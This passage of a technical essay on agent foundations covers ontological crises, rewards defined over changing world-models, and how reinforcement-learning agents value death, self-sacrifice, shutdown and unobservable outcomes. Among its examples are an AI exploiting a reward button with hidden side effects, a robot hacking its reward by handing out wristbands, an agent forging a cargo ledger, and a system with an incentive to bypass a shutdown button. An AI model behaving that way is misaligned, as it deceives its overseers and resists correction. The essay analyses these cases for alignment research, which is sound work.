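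A reward computed from observations would still be defined after the model is replaced, because the agent's possible observations stay the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for that. Hibbard's agent would have to match its designer's descriptions to the new model again.

### Matching old states to new ones

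De Blanc keeps the old reward function and translates the new states into old ones. His map $\phi$ gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the reward of a new state is the average of the old rewards under that distribution. The map should depend only on how the two models behave. If the models are identical except for the names of their states, $\phi$ should map each new state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

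His models are POMDPs with finitely many states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probabilities of the observations in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. He also looks for a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, we can use $\phi$ to translate the current state into the old model, apply $x$ there and use $\psi$ to translate the result back. If the maps are good, $\psi T_0^x \phi$ is close to $T_1^x$.

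De Blanc measures the mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is 0 if the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are the same and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to what happens under $P$. If $P$ is certain of an outcome to which $Q$ gives probability $q$, the divergence is $-\ln q$. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. The best pair of maps minimises

$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi).$$

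The last two terms follow his description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula do not have matching sizes there.

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it gets a reward of 1 for standing at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and the best of ten runs gave this translation.

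| New cell | Counterpart in the old corridor | Translated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | cell 1 | 0 |
| 2 | cell 2 | 0 |
| 3 | cell 2 or cell 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | cell 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | cell 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The two models match less closely in the middle. A step right from new cell 3 leads to new cell 4, but going through the old corridor gives new cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but new cell 3 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. If the old reward had been for standing in old cell 2, the agent would now get 1 in new cell 2 and about 0.5 in new cell 3, which is a sensible compromise but not obviously what the designer wanted.

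De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he hopes to start work on the subject. The method covers only finite models and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, his program got stuck in several local optima. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if the new model is continuous.

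### Rewards that need no translation

Kosoy avoids the crisis by never attaching rewards to a particular model's states. An instrumental reward gives a value to every state of any POMDP with the same actions and observations. In the corridor, the designer could define the reward by an experiment in which the agent steps left, then right, and scores 1 if it sees that it is at the right end. This experiment picks out the right end of any corridor with at least three cells, so the agent does not have to revise the reward when it discovers the fifth cell.

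The designer now has to write a function that covers every possible environment, including those she has never imagined. Two experiments that always give the same result in her model can give different results outside it.

| Experiment | Where it scores 1 in four cells | Where it scores 1 in five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Step left, then right, and check for the right end | the right end | the right end |
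| Step left three times and check that the left end first appears on the third step | the right end | one cell short of the right end |

De Blanc considers the second answer to be at the limit of plausibility, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. A designer who had only thought about four cells would have no reason to notice the difference between the experiments.

Kosoy considers how a designer might start with a reward on one POMDP and extend it to all instrumental states. The extension has to be affine, which restricts the initial reward if some of the original states are mixtures of others.

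One option is to choose the extension with the smallest *norm*, which is roughly the one that varies least. In the example of the box with two levers, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a clang from the left and the right lever. Suppose the designer's model has only two states, one in which both levers clang, with reward 1, and one in which neither does, with reward 0. Every affine extension then has the form $R = bp + cq$ with $b + c = 1$. A natural norm here is $|b| + |c|$, the difference between the highest and the lowest reward that any box can get. Its minimum is 1, which it reaches for every $b$ from 0 to 1. A box in which only the left lever clangs, a case the designer's model left out, has reward $b$, so its reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The ordinary Euclidean norm, $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$, is smallest only at $b = 0.5$, but Kosoy points out that the natural norms on instrumental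 states are not Euclidean. She expects the choice to be non-unique in most cases and suspects that this approach may not be very useful. Choosing a special projection from all instrumental states onto those that the original model covers has the same drawback.

Her other option is to prefer simplicity. An instrumental reward can be described by the shortest program that computes its experiment and scoring rule. The designer could take the extension with the shortest program, or average over all extensions, giving simpler ones more weight. In the corridor this seems to favour the first experiment, which doesn't need to count steps. For the box, the shortest program would probably pull one lever and score a clang, with the choice of lever depending arbitrarily on the programming language. Averaging would give the missing case a reward of about one half if the language treated both levers alike.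 Kosoy leaves both options to future research.

She also doubts that de Blanc's map produces an instrumental reward, since she does not know whether it respects the affine condition and sees no reason why it should. This problem does not arise in the corridor example, because none of the nine cells in the two corridors is equivalent to a mixture of others, so some instrumental reward fits any values we give them. But in her own three-state example, the map can produce a reward that is not instrumental. If the old model is the hypothesis $T_+$ and the new model is an exact copy with other names, de Blanc's method matches the transitions perfectly. It therefore copies the old rewards, giving 1 to one state and 0 to another that no experiment can distinguish from it. The original reward had the same fault, so the example does not show whether the map can turn an instrumental reward into one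 that is not.

### Values that refer to a human's model

The crisis looks different if the old model belongs to a person and the new one to a machine that works for her. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people value things like trees, cars and the happiness of others, which are *latent variables* in their models of the world, inferred from what they see and hear. A person wants others to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may never learn whether they are. He later gave the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never find out, but you would not have got what you wanted.

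The machine may predict the world badly if it uses her model, but a better model may not contain the variables she cares about. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The concept of a tree is more likely to carry over to a better model, because learning about one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern.

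A designer would need a way to tell which variable in the machine's model, if any, corresponds to a given variable in the person's model. Wentworth offers no such method but explains why two obvious substitutes fail. If the machine shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them, it may learn that she prefers unreported massacres to reported ones. If it asks her to rank its actions instead, she has to predict their effects with her own model, which may be unable to represent them, just as a premodern thinker's model couldn't represent genetic engineering. Watching her behaviour isn't enough either, because it doesn't reveal how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

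One commenter argued that an advanced AI would find the right variables by understanding English sentences. The reply was that the designer also has to make the AI act on what she means. An AI that earns reward whenever she presses a button may understand her request for a fusion generator and still give her a design whose side effects she notices only after she has pressed the button. Language models now interpret such requests well, which strengthens the commenter's argument about finding the variables but doesn't change what the training signal rewards.

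In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy called the question important but not very novel, since de Blanc had posed nearly the same one for a single agent. She thought Wentworth had overlooked that the person is still learning, so the person's wrong model is better seen as a prior. Her own proposal starts from a fixed model that leaves many probabilities unspecified. Every hypothesis the agent considers must refine this model and include a map from its own detailed states to the fixed model's states, which determine the rewards. De Blanc, by contrast, has to search for a map after the agent's model has been replaced.

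For the corridor, the fixed model could have three states, "left end", "middle" and "right end", where a step right from the middle leads either to the middle again or to the right end. Corridors of four and five cells both refine this model, and the reward stays at the right end in each. A circular corridor also fits if every cell counts as middle, but the agent would then never earn the reward. That is one answer to the problem of the ghosts, though a person who stopped believing in them might prefer to revise what she values. The proposal also loses some of the guarantees of instrumental rewards. Kosoy says it is unclear how well such an agent can learn when no observation distinguishes two of its hypotheses.

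Kosoy agrees with Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, that a machine should adopt the person's prior as well as her utility function, because otherwise the person would have no reason to trust its plans. Kosoy says the machine could still do better than the person because it has different sensors and actions, including the use of a computer.

### Values without complete worlds

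In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) doubts that values must be defined over complete worlds. He argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a world is a full physical configuration of the universe and a computable function assigns each world its utility. Under this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

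His alternative comes from the *Jeffrey–Bolker* framework in decision theory, which starts with events the agent can have beliefs about, such as "the vase is whole". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but no event has to describe the world completely. Each event has a probability $P$ and a utility $U$, and for two events that exclude each other these must satisfy

$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

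Suppose the robot values a whole vase at 10, then learns that people can glue broken vases back together, and believes that a whole vase has a 20% chance of being a glued one. It could value a glued vase at 6 and an undamaged one at 11, since $0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 11 = 10$, or it could value both at 10. The old value keeps its meaning without any list of states, but it does not determine the new values. The robot also still needs sensible beliefs about how "the vase is whole" relates to whatever its new physics describes, and these beliefs do what de Blanc's map did.

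Demski also wants to allow utilities that no program can compute from a complete world. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and $-10$ if it never does. Nobody can confirm "never" by checking finitely many days, and Kosoy's continuity condition excludes such a reward for the same reason. When utilities are assigned to events, the agent needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest among the days on which it might first press the button, giving each day half as much as the day before. The event "I will press it" then has a probability of 1/2 at the start and 1/9 after three days without a press. The agent's expected utility therefore falls from 0 to about $-7.8$ over those days, though an agent with this utility would press the button at once.

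In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but found only a hint of a solution. She thought a full solution would have to specify the language of the events and how their values change with observations, and prove something about the resulting agent. She also denied that we have to give up utility functions, because one of her own theories, whose ontology consists of computations, keeps them. In response to the button example, she imagined a machine that runs a randomly chosen program and presses the button when the program halts. Anyone can simulate this machine day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, so the values of events can be uncomputable too.

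Another reviewer, Ben Pace, said the essay had changed his background view of rationality. He thought that if he had woken up in a world of wands and spells, he could still have acted sensibly, so his reasoning could not have started from physics. Demski later explained that he had combined separate claims, and that an agent can assign beliefs and utilities to events whether or not the utilities are computable.

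He would rather build on *logical induction*, a theory in which an agent may update its expectations in any way that others cannot easily exploit for money. He concedes that if delay has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing it would eventually press it. The agent's beliefs would be coherent at every step. He leaves open how its designers could give it feedback that prevents this mistake.

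## A bodyguard robot that may be destroyed

An agent that replaces its model of the world still goes on acting and observing. Kosoy's theory assumes that every agent does so forever, which is a problem when an agent should sacrifice itself. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot whose main purpose is to keep one person alive. Assassins shoot at this person, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. If this would give the person time to escape, or someone else time to stop the assassins, the robot should block the bullets even though they will destroy it. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to survive, because it can usually do more for the goal if it keeps functioning. The bodyguard is an exception, and everything it achieves by blocking the bullets happens after its last observation.

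### One reward for every death

The simplest way to fit death into the theory is to add a special observation, $\bot$, that the agent always receives after its death and never before. After death, the probabilities of future observations are the same whether or not the client escaped. All deaths therefore belong to the same instrumental state, and an instrumental reward function has to give that state a single reward $d$.

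Suppose the designer wants a reward of 1 for every step the client is alive. If the client is dead but the robot still works, she wants a reward of 0.1, because the robot can guard someone else. If the client is dead and the robot is destroyed, the reward should be 0. The robot sees either one gunman, whom it can stop, or two gunmen, who will kill the client whatever it does. The table gives the total rewards for $\gamma = 0.9$.

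| Situation | Step aside | Block, as the designer wants it valued | Block, with a fixed reward for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gunman | 1 | 10 | $10d$ |
| Two gunmen | 1 | 0 | $10d$ |

The robot should block the bullet only when there is one gunman. However, it blocks in both situations if $d$ is above 0.1 and in neither if $d$ is below 0.1. A semi-instrumental reward could depend on how many gunmen the robot saw, but only as far as the robot's history shows what will happen to the client.

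### Ghosts and dead states

Deaths could differ in their instrumental states if the agent lived on as what Kosoy calls a *ghost*, which keeps observing the real world but whose actions have no effect. A ghost that will see its client drive away is in a different instrumental state from one that will see the client's funeral, so the two can have different rewards.

Kosoy thinks a prior that favours short programs might produce such hypotheses by itself. If an AI watches a room through a camera, a program that simulates the room can go on generating images after someone switches the AI off, and making the images stop at that moment would presumably take extra code.

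Let $g$ be the probability the bodyguard gives to becoming a ghost, and suppose it otherwise expects $\bot$ forever, with a reward of 0. Blocking one gunman's bullet is then worth $10g$, so the robot does it if $g$ is above 0.1. With two gunmen it always steps aside. This is the right behaviour, but it depends on $g$, which experience can't correct because both hypotheses predict the same observations for as long as the robot works. A robot with a $g$ of 0.09 would let its client die, and the choice of programming language used to measure length in the prior could make the difference between 0.09 and 0.11. Kosoy calls the ghost "a very fragile construct" and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour.

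A more direct solution is to include the client's fate in the model. The designer can use a POMDP with many dead states that have different rewards. All of them produce $\bot$, and actions have no effect in them. One dead state can also lead to another. For example, a client who has lost her bodyguard might have a 5% chance of dying at each later step. The dead state in which she is alive is then worth $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.95)$, or about 6.9. If the robot thinks blocking leads to this state with probability $p$, and otherwise to one worth 0, it should block when $p$ is above 0.145.

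This approach handles the bodyguard easily, but no observation distinguishes the dead states, so their rewards are unobservable and the problem is unlearnable, as in Kosoy's three-state example. Kosoy hopes to save the approach by requiring less than the best policy under the prior and proving a weaker property than learnability.

The robot can still use some of what it learns while it works. If it has often seen people outrun a gunman, it can expect its client to do the same, provided its prior assumes that people run just as fast once the robot is gone. It can never test this assumption, but people who buy life insurance make a similar one, and few of them would call it reckless.

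### An adviser who knows the traps

Death is usually a trap, and Kosoy's regret bound for imperceptible rewards assumes that there are no traps. A general-purpose algorithm that explores at random will eventually enter every trap it comes across. Kosoy's other line of work, *delegative reinforcement learning* (DRL), drops the no-traps assumption and gives the agent an adviser. It is meant for tasks such as surgery, rescue or controlling a spaceship, where a simulation leaves out too much and a fatal mistake in training is unacceptable.

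At each step, a DRL agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which has the same effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees the action and the result. The adviser must be *sane*, which means never taking an action that destroys value in the long run and, in every state, taking the best long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon > 0$. This requirement is modest enough that an adviser who picks actions at random is sane if nothing in the environment can do lasting damage. An agent that always delegated to such an adviser would do badly.

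Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and what the adviser would do in it. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. It uses posterior sampling, but before each action it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If one does not, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser.

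The two-lever example from the opening section shows why this works. When pulling the wrong lever jams both, an agent acting alone has a regret of 4.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A DRL agent delegates the first pull. A sane adviser who knows which lever is good has to pull that one, so the agent learns which it is without risk, never needs to delegate again and has no regret.

Kosoy proves that, in general, the normalised regret falls at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. With all constants set to 1, an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead has a regret of at most about 0.1 and delegates about ten times. The real constants can be large. For example, the regret bound contains a factor of $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ hypotheses, which is about 32 when $N$ is ten.

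Kosoy suggests combining DRL with instrumental rewards to account for death. Every hypothesis would divide the states into living and dead ones, under four assumptions:

- In a dead state, the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next.
- A dead state never leads back to a living one.
- The rewards of dead states can be anything.
- The reward of a living state depends only on its instrumental state, and the agent knows a safe way to measure it, or can learn one from a list of candidates.

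The adviser supplies the values that the agent can't measure. An adviser's sanity depends on value, not on whether the robot survives, so a sane adviser may destroy the robot. In the bodyguard's table, letting the client die when there is one gunman reduces the reward by 0.9 at every later step, so stepping aside is the trap in that case, while blocking is the trap when there are two gunmen. If the robot is unsure and delegates, the adviser blocks when there is one gunman and steps aside when there are two.

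When the adviser uses the robot to block a bullet and the robot is destroyed, the robot has done the right thing but can't use what it learned. It therefore learns about the value of its death mainly from occasions when the adviser declines to sacrifice it, or takes a risk that it happens to survive. The adviser also has to be available at the critical moment and decide before the gunman fires. And since a DRL agent approaches the policy that is best according to the adviser's beliefs, an adviser who is wrong about the client's chances will lead the robot to sacrifice itself needlessly or to let the client die when it could have saved them.

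Kosoy thought it plausible that these assumptions would allow a reasonable regret bound, but she left the proof to future work, and no proof appears to have followed. Her published theorem does not cover this case. It assumes finitely many hypotheses about environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and a reward function that the agent knows. If all dead states produce $\bot$, the agent cannot see which one it is in. An earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer in one respect, because its adviser knows the reward function and the agent does not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *New paper* (2019) that the DRL models still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, although Kosoy believes they capture some of the most essential features of the problem.

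Under the proposal, a DRL agent will assist with its own shutdown if the adviser responds to a delegation by shutting it down and some permissible reward function would recommend the shutdown. Kosoy argues that the agent can't avoid this by building a second agent that lacks this disposition, because building one may be irreversible and therefore needs the adviser's approval.

She also speculates that people who die for their families or for the greater good are following advice of this kind, having learned from society what a world without them is worth. On this account, it makes sense for one person to sacrifice themselves but not for all of humanity to do so, because nobody would be left to give the advice. Kosoy finds this compatible with intuition.

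### Missing probability as a chance of death

Death arises in the theory of universal agents even though nobody explicitly added it. Some of the programs considered by AIXI, the idealised agent from the discussion of the delusion box, eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. AIXI therefore has to use *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities may add up to less than 1. For example, a program might assign a probability of 0.6 to a light room and 0.3 to a dark room, and allow nothing else, which leaves 0.1 unassigned.

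This shortfall is the *semimeasure loss*. For an environment $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha),$$

where $e$ runs over the possible *percepts*, each of which consists of an observation and a reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses an action only after a percept has arrived, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again.

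They prove that this kind of death has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The value of a policy is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability, and the missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to that sum. An agent can therefore account for its death without representing it explicitly.

Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but here it can change whether the agent prefers to live, because death is always worth 0. Suppose the best an agent can do is earn 0.3 at every step. Dying is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living earns $-0.7$ at every step, but dying is still worth 0 because it has no explicit reward to reduce. The agent now prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards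 are never negative and some action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes any action that leads to certain death.

This does not solve the bodyguard problem, because missing probability fixes $d$ at 0. With the rewards in the table, the robot therefore always steps aside. If the designer shifts all the rewards below 0, it steps in front of every bullet, including those fired by two gunmen.

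Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a designer could use negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent given such rewards would seek its own death, so it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

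An agent that doesn't know its environment also has difficulty learning how dangerous that environment is. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to each step carrying a 10% risk of death, and 50% to there being no risk. The probability of surviving ten steps is about 0.35 if the risk is real and 1 if it isn't, so an agent that survives them lowers its probability that the risk is real from 50% to 26%. After 50 steps, that probability is 0.5%. Only the agent's death would be evidence that the risk is real, and the agent can't learn from that. Of a hundred agents that face the risk, about 35 survive ten steps, and all of them have become more confident that they are safe.

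Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death, given what it actually does, tends to 0 in the long run even if the true chance does not. The estimate need not tend to 0 for actions it never takes. An agent that always stays back from a cliff learns nothing about the fall and may go on believing that it would be fatal. But a bodyguard robot that has survived many shootings may come to regard bullets as harmless and stop considering whether protecting its client is worth the risk.

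### What an ended history is worth

AIXI ordinarily maximises a sum of rewards, so a history that ends early has fewer rewards to add up. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only a finite history, and a utility function defined only on infinite histories is undefined for finite ones. Wyeth and Hutter therefore have to decide what value to give such histories when they extend AIXI to other utility functions.

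If the missing probability is a chance of death, the designer must also assign utilities to finite histories. This gives the bodyguard's designer more freedom than a single $d$. She can assign a high utility to histories that end with the robot in front of one gunman and a low utility to those that end with it in front of two. Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. The difference in utility between dying at step $t$ and living on must therefore approach zero as $t$ grows. A constant reward per step after death meets this requirement if later steps count for less and less, but a bonus of 10 for dying at any time does not.

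Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance, since a program that stops predicting may just have no more information for the agent. The missing 0.1 could then belong to any continuations of the history. The agent considers every probability distribution that divides it among them, and judges a policy by the lowest expected utility that any of these distributions gives. Mathematicians call this quantity a *Choquet integral*.

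If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, as death does in the usual theory, so the two interpretations agree. The pessimistic value also has a computational advantage: under certain conditions, a program can approximate it from below. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism.

Their example of a "perilous" environment shows how much depends on the choice. At each step the agent takes action 1 or action 2. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$, starting with $t=1$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

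$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 1 = 1.$$

An agent that always takes action 2 is still alive to collect its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so it gets

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The safe policy is better, but only because every step after death counts as 0. We can extend the example by giving the agent a reward of $d$ for each of those steps. The risky agent is dead at step $t$ with probability $1 - 2^{-t}$, which adds

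$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}(1 - 2^{-t})\,d = \frac{2d}{3}$$

to its value. The risky policy is then worth $(2+2d)/3$, which exceeds 1 as soon as $d$ exceeds 1/2.

| What follows the end of the interaction | $d$ | Value of the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 1 at every step | −1 | 0 | safe |
| Nothing, as in the usual theory | 0 | 0.67 | safe |
| Half the safe reward | 0.5 | 1 | equal |
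| The worst continuation with rewards of 1 or 2 | 1 | 1.33 | risky |
| The reward that the agent would have had | 2 | 2 | risky |

The fourth row gives the pessimistic value under ignorance. Since this environment has no reward of 0, the worst continuation the agent can imagine brings a reward of 1 at every step, so a pessimistic agent chooses the risky policy. Shifting the rewards has an effect here too. If the designer subtracts 2 from both rewards and leaves death at 0, the safe policy is worth $-1$ and the risky one 0, which are the values in the last row of the table minus 2.

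For a bodyguard, $d$ would depend on whether the client survived, so it couldn't be the same constant for every death. If action 2 meant standing in the line of fire, and the client's survival were worth 1 per step after the robot's death, the robot should take the risk only if the client had a better than even chance of surviving.

### Compensating the agent

A designer may not know how to value an agent's death, or may not want the agent to care about it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe ways to make an agent indifferent to an event by adjusting its reward. They intend these methods for reward functions too complicated for the designer to fully understand.

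One method gives the agent a constant total reward $c$ in every history in which the event happens. If the agent cannot influence the probability of the event, $c$ has no effect on which policy is best, and the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. Someone whose total winnings are fixed whenever a coin lands heads would bet on tails at any odds. Likewise, a bodyguard robot whose total reward is constant whenever it is struck by lightning would make no arrangements for its client in case that happened. The result doesn't apply to bullets, because the robot can choose whether to stand in front of them.

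For a change in what the agent should pursue, Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *corrective reward*. Suppose the reward function changes from $R$ to $R'$ after a history $h$. At that moment, the agent receives

$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi, h),$$

which is the most it could have expected under the old reward function minus what its policy $\pi$ will earn under the new one. Together with its later earnings, this always comes to $V^*(R, h)$. Before the change, the agent therefore acts as if $R$ would last forever, and afterwards it pursues $R'$.

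Their example is a robot at a concert that first gives wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns 1 for each drink it sells and is penalised if a human check finds that it gave a wristband to the wrong person, but such checks are rare. The robot earns about 0.99 per guest if it gives everyone a wristband, compared with 0.50 if it guesses their ages honestly. The corrective reward cancels what it would gain from the extra drinks, so the robot goes back to judging guests by how old they look. At the bar, it still serves everyone with a wristband.

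The agent receives no reward after death or shutdown, so the compensation for either is all the reward it would otherwise have expected. In the perilous environment, a $d$ of 2 exactly offsets the lost rewards. The risky policy is then worth 2, as if it carried no risk, and the agent accepts an even chance of death at every step for one extra unit of reward.

The size of the payment depends on when the designer calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which an AI system that is shut down receives what it would have expected on reaching the shutdown button. This can leave the system with a reason to avoid the button. If it expects 4 at the button and 6 from a route that bypasses the button, a payment of 4 will not stop it from taking that route. The paper suggests instead paying what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

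Compensation can also be unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the corrective reward, so it has no reason to preserve it. They propose a slightly different reward that the agent would have a reason to keep.

Suppose a bodyguard robot that is destroyed blocking a bullet receives, as compensation, the reward it would have received had it survived. With one gunman, that reward is 10, compared with 1 for stepping aside, so the robot blocks. With two gunmen, the client dies whether or not the robot blocks, and the robot receives 1 either way, so it has no reason to avoid destroying itself needlessly. The compensation also doesn't depend on how much the client still needs a bodyguard. If she has a 5% chance of dying at each step without one, her survival is worth 6.9, but the robot receives 10.

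## A ship that has left the observable universe

A bodyguard robot that dies blocking a bullet never learns whether its client escaped. An agent can also survive but lose the ability to observe the outcome it cares about. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a spaceship that travels at nearly the speed of light to a distant supercluster, a large group of galaxies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so once the passengers have founded a colony there, no message from them can reach home. He asks whether the ship would still be worth launching for the sake of the people who would live there happily.

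One commenter on the essay described the situation in terms of light cones. The *future light cone* of an event contains everything that a signal from that event could reach. The colony lies in the future light cone of the sender at launch, but no later version of the sender lies in the future light cone of the colony. So what the sender does before launch can affect the colony, but nothing in the colony can ever affect the sender. Alice could pay for a survey of the villages she had helped, and Clippy could open the shutter, but no experiment could show the sender how the colony is doing.

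### Reasons to believe in the passengers

The idea that the passengers stop existing once nobody at home can interact with them conflicts with known physics. Yudkowsky considers this idea for a single photon sent into the void between superclusters, which the expansion of space eventually carries beyond reach. If the photon vanished at that moment, energy would not be conserved, and the laws of physics would have to treat the sender's position as special.

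He supports this with the form of Occam's razor that AIXI uses, which favours hypotheses with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the laws it describes, not on how many things obey them, so a billion extra galaxies don't make it longer. Adding a rule that deletes whatever crosses our horizon would. If the rule took 20 bits to write down, the laws with the rule would start out about a million times less probable than the laws without it. Both predict the same observations, so no evidence would change that ratio.

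Yudkowsky argues that we don't need a separate belief about the photon, because experiments support the general laws, and those laws imply that the photon goes on existing. He calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. Someone who thinks, without any reason to, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out believes in an *additional* invisible, and Yudkowsky doubts that we should ever hold such beliefs. Kosoy's three-state example differs from the ship because no tested law lets the agent infer which of the two actions leads to the good state, so the agent's odds come from an arbitrary prior. We can partly predict how the ship's passengers will fare from what we know about food, engines and people.

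One commenter replied that there is nothing to argue about, because someone who denies that anything exists beyond the horizon expects exactly the same experiences as someone who doesn't. But if both cared about the passengers, they would make different decisions before the ship launched. Another commenter imagined a box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. He wrote that he could never interact with that person either, but he still gave the box a distinct negative value.

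A designer must also be able to say which passengers she means. *The Fabric of Real Things* describes a view on which we can refer to anything we can reach by tracing causal links forwards or backwards. The sender saw the shipyard, the shipyard built the ship, and the ship went over the horizon. The first link is an observation, and a general law that the sender has seen at work elsewhere supports the others.

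### Supplies for the voyage

We can compare every kind of reward by applying each to the same decision about the ship, which neither Yudkowsky nor Kosoy does. Before launch, an agent can afford either extra supplies, which raise the probability that the colony survives from 0.5 to 0.9, or a clinic at home, but not both. A surviving colony is worth 10 in total, counted from the moment the ship crosses the horizon, and a failed one is worth 0. The clinic is worth 2, and the agent can visit it at any time. Until the crossing, the passengers are well and the ship looks the same from home, with or without the extra supplies.

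| The reward depends on | Buy the supplies | Build the clinic | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest observation | 0 | 2 | clinic |
| the current instrumental state | 0 | 2 | clinic |
| the hidden state, including the colony | 9 | 7 | supplies |
| the history and the instrumental state, with 0.9 and 0.5 written into the formula | 9 | 7 | supplies |

A reward based on the latest observation can depend on the passengers only while the agent sees them. After the ship leaves the observable universe, the sky looks the same whether the colony thrives or fails. The designer could assign some value to an empty sky, but the agent would receive that value whichever choice it made.

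Kosoy's instrumental rewards can't depend on the colony's fate either, because after the crossing no course of action leads to an observation that depends on the passengers. A thriving colony and a dead one therefore correspond to the same instrumental state, as do the bodyguard's different deaths. The designer could try to avoid this by rewarding the agent for a full hold while the ship is in dock, where someone could look inside. But the agent would then get the same reward for food that spoils after the crossing, if no inspection could detect the fault. She could instead reward it for a ledger at home that lists the cargo, but the agent might be able to forge the ledger.

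The state-based reward gives the answer most people would want. The supplies are worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while the clinic is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 2 = 7$. The problem is unlearnable, as in the three-state example, but the agent, like the bodyguard, can use what it learns from people it can see. Suppose volunteers live on the same supplies in a sealed building on Earth, and the results suggest that the true figure is 0.6 rather than 0.9. The agent now expects 6 from the supplies and builds the clinic, provided that, under its prior, food keeps people alive in the same way on both sides of the horizon.

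A semi-instrumental reward can count the passengers only more awkwardly. Since the instrumental state contains nothing about them after the crossing, the formula can include just one number for their welfare in each history. The history records whether the agent bought the supplies, so the designer can write 9 for histories in which it did and 5 for those in which it did not. This makes the reward equal to the perceived effective reward. But the designer's belief that the colony has a 90% chance is built into the 9, just as a model of the cupboard was built into the vase formula $0.9^n$. When the volunteers' results come in, the agent will go on valuing the supplies at 9 unless the designer has also written down how every possible test result should change the number.

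The state-based reward avoids this because it keeps what the designer wants separate from what the agent believes. But it needs a list of states that includes the colony, so a better model of the world can cause an ontological crisis.

### Wanting what one will never experience

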